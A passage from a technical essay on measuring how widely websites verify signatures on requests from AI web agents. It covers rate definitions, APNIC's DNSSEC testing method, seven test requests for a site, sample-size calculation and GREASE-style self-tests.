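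Developers can fool themselves in the same way. Meunier and Major's draft includes sample signed requests that programmers can use to test their code. They wrote the samples to pass, so a function that returned "valid" for everything would accept them all. Two of the samples, kept for an older header format, expired on January 1, 2025, so a checker that tests dates should now reject them.

### Four rates

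People who say a scheme has "reached 90%" may mean any of four things. The table defines them and gives each an invented figure. The figures assume that in one week agents send 10,000 honest orders and impostors send 200 forged ones, all unsigned, spread evenly across many shops.

| Rate | What it counts | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | Honest requests that carry a valid signature | 9,000 of 10,000 (90%) |
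| Checked | Requests that reach a shop that tests signatures | 6,120 of 10,200 (60%) |
| Enforced | Forged requests that a shop refuses for lack of proof | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Wrongly refused | Honest requests that a shop refuses for lack of proof | 100 of 10,000 (1%) |

In this example, the shops that enforce signatures receive only a tenth of the orders. They stop 20 forgeries, and the other 180 succeed, even though nine in ten honest orders are signed. The same shops refuse 100 of their 1,000 honest orders for lacking a signature, so they turn away five honest customers for every impostor. They refuse 10% of their honest orders, but the overall rate is only 1% because most shops refuse none.

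People can easily confuse the checking and signing rates of DNSSEC, the signing scheme for domain names. CircleID, an online publication about internet infrastructure, cites 2025 figures from Barbara Jantzen and Peter Thomassen of 36% for checking and 7% for signing. Someone who took "DNSSEC is at 36%" to mean the signing rate would overestimate the share of signed domains about fivefold.

### How APNIC tests with a bad signature

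APNIC, the organisation that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, has measured DNSSEC checking every day since 2014. APNIC's *How we measure* (2023) describes the method. APNIC buys 15 to 20 million online advertisement impressions a day, and a small script in each advertisement makes the viewer's browser fetch two web addresses, one with a valid DNSSEC signature and one with a deliberately invalid signature. The browser looks up both names through a server called a resolver, which should withhold the answer for the invalid name if it checks signatures.

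APNIC runs the servers for both addresses, so it can see in its logs which lookups and page requests arrive. Each test uses names that nobody has used before, because a resolver could otherwise answer from its cache without sending a new lookup.

| What APNIC's logs show | APNIC's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Resolver fetches the keys for both names, and the browser loads only the valid address | The user is protected |
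| Resolver fetches the keys for both names, and the browser loads both addresses | Partial checking |
| Anything else | No checking |

The middle row counts users who have at least one resolver that checks but who still reach the bad address. When one resolver withholds an answer, the user's device usually asks the next on its list, and if that one doesn't check, the device gets the bad address anyway. A shop can have the same problem if its website verifies agents but the interface behind its phone app does not.

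The test needs the valid address as well as the invalid one, because otherwise APNIC would count a user with a broken connection as protected. The mail studies of 2015 and 2017 also sent messages that should fail. The upload tests on social platforms used only genuine marks, so they show which platforms read a mark but not whether any platform verifies signatures.

### Seven requests to send to a site

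A tester can do the same with a site that is said to verify agents. The tester should use their own site or get the owner's written permission, because several of these requests are forgeries and an owner who isn't expecting them can't tell a test from an attack.

The tester needs a signing key and two web addresses they control, here agent.example and other.example. The key should be new, because Meunier and Major advise sites to reject the sample keys printed in their draft. Each result below is valid, invalid or undecided, the three outcomes used in the draft.

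| What the tester sends | Result the draft calls for | What the draft leaves to the site |
|---|---|---|
| A valid signature, with the key published at agent.example | Valid, credited to agent.example | Whether to admit the agent, and on what terms |
| The same, with a signed part changed afterwards | Invalid | Whether to refuse the request |
| A signature past its expiry time | Invalid | Whether to refuse it, and how long a lifetime to accept |
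| An exact copy of an earlier request | Valid, unless the site tracks reuse | Whether to track reuse, and whether to demand a new signature |
| The key from agent.example, in a request that names other.example | Undecided, and the site must not credit other.example | Whether to admit the request as unidentified |
| A signature that names an address where the key list doesn't load | Undecided, or valid if the site has a current stored copy | What to do with undecided requests |
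| A well-known agent's name with no signature | None, because there is nothing to check | Everything, including whether to ask for a signature |

The draft specifies what a site should conclude about a signature but almost never what it should do next. A site may answer with error 400 if it can't read the signature headers, should use 403 if it wants a signature that the agent didn't send, and may use 429 if someone has reused a signature too often. But a site that finds a signature invalid and serves the page anyway still follows the draft.

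A tester who sees only the returned pages can't tell whether a site checks signatures but lets bad ones through, or never checks them at all. The site's own logs can answer the question. The tester's logs can partly answer it too, because a site must fetch the keys published at a new address before it can verify a signature from there. If the site never requests the keys, it isn't checking the signature. A request means the site has at least started to check, though it may not finish.

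Some details can spoil the test:

- The altered request has to change something that the signature covers. If the signature covers only the site's name, a changed page address leaves it valid, and the site is right to accept it.
- The valid request from agent.example has to go before the one that names other.example. The mistake under test is storing a key without the address it came from, and a site can't make it until it has stored the key.
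- The case of the missing key list needs two runs, one with an address the site has never seen and one with an address whose keys it has stored.
- Meunier and Major allow a site to remember a failed download for up to five minutes, so a tester who repairs the list and retries at once may get a stale answer.
- The expired signature should be hours out of date, because a few seconds could fall within the allowance a site makes for clocks that disagree.

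The tester should also send the valid request again at the end. If the site now refuses it, an earlier forgery may have got the tester blocked, and the refusals in between are weak evidence that the site really checks. The tester should send the whole set to the checkout as well as the home page, since a site can check requests on some pages and not others.

Together, the responses show where the weakness is. A shop that refuses the altered and expired signatures but accepts the unsigned request already checks signatures, which is the harder part, and only needs a policy for unsigned orders. If a shop refuses the valid request, it is turning away honest agents, and the tester should find out why before testing anything else.

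### How many sites to test

Seven requests describe one site. To estimate a rate for the web, a researcher needs a random sample of sites, and the size depends on how precise the answer has to be:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here n is the number of sites, p is the expected rate, e is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a rate of about 20%, within 3 percentage points either way:

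n = 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.03² = 682.95

The researcher needs 683 sites for a margin of 3 points. Halving the margin to 1.5 points requires four times as many, about 2,732. A researcher who can't estimate the rate should assume 50%, the worst case, which requires 1,068 sites for a 3-point margin. Each group needs its own full sample, so comparing the customers of two content delivery networks requires 683 sites from each.

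The obstacle is getting permission from site owners. At the response rate of nine in 4,000 from Hu and colleagues' mail survey, recruiting 683 sites would take about 300,000 letters, and the owners who agreed would probably be more careful than the rest. Requesting public pages under a well-known name without a signature, as the cloaking study did, is less intrusive, but it covers only the last of the seven cases.

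A bigger sample also doesn't fix a faulty test. When Chen and colleagues compared the contents of pages, a simple comparison wrongly flagged 7.2% of sites because pages change between visits. They then set thresholds from repeated visits by the same browser and planted differences on their own test site. The corrected method found 97% of the planted differences and raised false alarms at under 1% of sites. Anyone testing signature checks should likewise try the seven requests first on a site known to check signatures and on one known not to.

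### Keeping the check in use

Software can lose an ability that nobody uses. Browser engineers saw this with TLS, the protocol that encrypts HTTPS connections. A browser opens a connection by listing the options it supports, and the server must ignore any it doesn't recognise, so that engineers can add new ones later. Some servers wrongly rejected unknown options. Nobody noticed because no browser was sending any, so the fault spread until browsers began sending a new option and connections failed.

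*Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) describes the remedy. The IETF reserved some meaningless values, and browsers add a few of them at random to the lists of supported options they send to servers. A correct server ignores these values, while a faulty one fails immediately, when its programmer is still working on it and before others copy the mistake. The values have to vary, or programmers would make an exception for the one they know. But a browser shouldn't change them on every connection, because a faulty server would then fail only sometimes, and the browser's automatic retries would hide the fault. Benjamin suggests keeping the choice fixed for a period such as one software release.

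The Web Bot Auth draft defines three kinds of pointer to an agent's keys and tells sites to ignore any kind they don't recognize. If agents occasionally sent a made-up fourth kind alongside a real one, this could reveal the checkers that fail on it before a real fourth kind existed.

GREASE finds software that refuses values it should accept. Finding software that skips a check requires sending it a value it should refuse. IETF's *Roughtime* (2026), a protocol for getting the time from servers that sign their answers, already uses GREASE this way. Its servers should send a fraction of their answers with an invalid signature and the wrong time. A device that doesn't check signatures ends up with a wrong clock, which somebody is likely to notice. Servers must never put a valid signature on a wrong time, so devices that check signatures discard the wrong answers and aren't harmed. The IETF's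 steering group approved the protocol for publication as an experimental specification in March 2026, according to IESG's *Document Action* (2026).

Agent companies could copy the idea by putting an invalid signature on, say, one in 10,000 of their requests for public pages, then resending the request with a valid one if the site refuses. This would work less well than in Roughtime. A site that skips the check just serves the page, so only the agent company learns of the fault and would have to tell the site. A site that does check may count the invalid signatures against the company and start blocking its honest users. Marking the requests as tests would prevent that, but then a site could check only the marked requests.

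The site, or the intermediary that checks signatures for it, can avoid both problems by testing itself. Its software could send an order with an altered signature to the site's checkout every hour and alert an engineer if the order goes through. This requires no outside cooperation, and within an hour it would detect that an engineer had switched off the check during a repair and forgotten to turn it back on. An hourly self-test is the adaptation most worth building into the checking libraries.

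### Who could publish the results

APNIC is the best model for publishing test results. APNIC Labs' *DNSSEC Validation Rate by country (%)* was still giving 30-day averages for each country in 2026, so anyone can see whether and where checking is rising. APNIC also sells neither signatures nor checks. But its method of testing through advertisements wouldn't work for agents, because the advertisements test the resolvers that serve ordinary users, and with agents it is the sites that need testing.

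No single party sees all four rates. Agent companies know how much of their own traffic they sign and how often sites refuse it, so they are best placed to publish figures on wrongful refusals. They also have a motive to do so, since they want sites to let their agents in. Content delivery networks and firewall vendors know how many customers check and what those customers do with the result. AWS's firewall already records its four labels in the site owner's metrics, so AWS could total them across all customers with little extra work. But vendors would be reporting on the success of their own products, and nobody outside could confirm the figures.

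Researchers could supply the outside check. Chen and colleagues present their method as an audit that others can repeat from their own networks, and say they will release the code once a venue accepts their paper. Researchers can't sign requests as OpenAI or Google, but a university could run an agent with its own published key and send the seven requests to sites that agreed to take part. A content delivery network could recruit those sites far more easily by offering the test to its customers as a setting. The university would then run the test and publish all the results.
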